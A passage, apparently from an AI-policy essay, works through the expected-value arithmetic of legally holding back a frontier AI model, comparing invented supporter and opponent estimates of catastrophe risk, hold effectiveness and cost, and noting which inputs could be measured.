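Suppose the hold costs $5 billion. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, about the value agencies would put on 100,000 deaths, the hold has to cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.5 percentage points to be worth its cost. For a $100 billion catastrophe, it has to cut the chance by more than 5 points, which is a lot to expect from holding one model.

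A disaster causing $1 billion in damage would only just meet California's legal definition. Preventing it could not justify a hold costing $5 billion, even if the disaster were otherwise certain, but it could justify a $1 million report that cut the disaster's probability by 0.1 percentage points. Lawmakers who use this definition to decide who must file reports therefore need a much higher threshold for deciding which models to hold.

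People on both sides could accept this formula and still disagree, because they would put different numbers into it. The invented figures below show how far apart two reasonable-sounding people can be.

| Input | Supporter of the hold | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from the catastrophe | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Chance that the model causes it without a hold | 2% | 0.2% |
| Share of that chance the hold removes | Half | A tenth |
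| Expected loss prevented | $10 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Cost of the hold | $5 billion | $15 billion |

The opponent puts the cost higher because a delay also holds up later models and might let a rival abroad catch up. Winter and Bullock would add that powerful AI could prevent catastrophes, such as a pandemic. If releasing the model on time would cut the chance of a $1 trillion pandemic by 0.1 percentage points, that adds $1 billion to the expected cost of the delay.

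The opponent also expects the hold to achieve less, because testers might miss the danger or another developer might release a similar model during the hold. If the opponent were persuaded that the chance of catastrophe is 2%, the expected loss prevented would rise only to $2 billion. If the opponent also agreed that the hold would remove half of that chance, the figure would rise to $10 billion, still less than the $15 billion cost.

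A law also has to pass this test repeatedly. If it held ten models a year at $5 billion each, it would cost $50 billion a year, and to justify that it would have to cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points in total. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is 20% could plausibly expect a cut that large, but someone who thinks it is 1% could not, because the risk could fall by at most 1 point. The second person could still support a law that tested all ten models and held only the one that did badly.

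Some of these inputs are easier to check than others. Economists could study what customers lost when Claude Fable 5 was offline for 18 days in June 2026, and how many switched to another model. Testers could estimate how much a hold achieves by spending a month testing older models whose flaws are already known and counting how many of those flaws they find. The chance of catastrophe is the hardest to estimate, because ten years without one would be likely whether the yearly risk was 0.2% or 2%.
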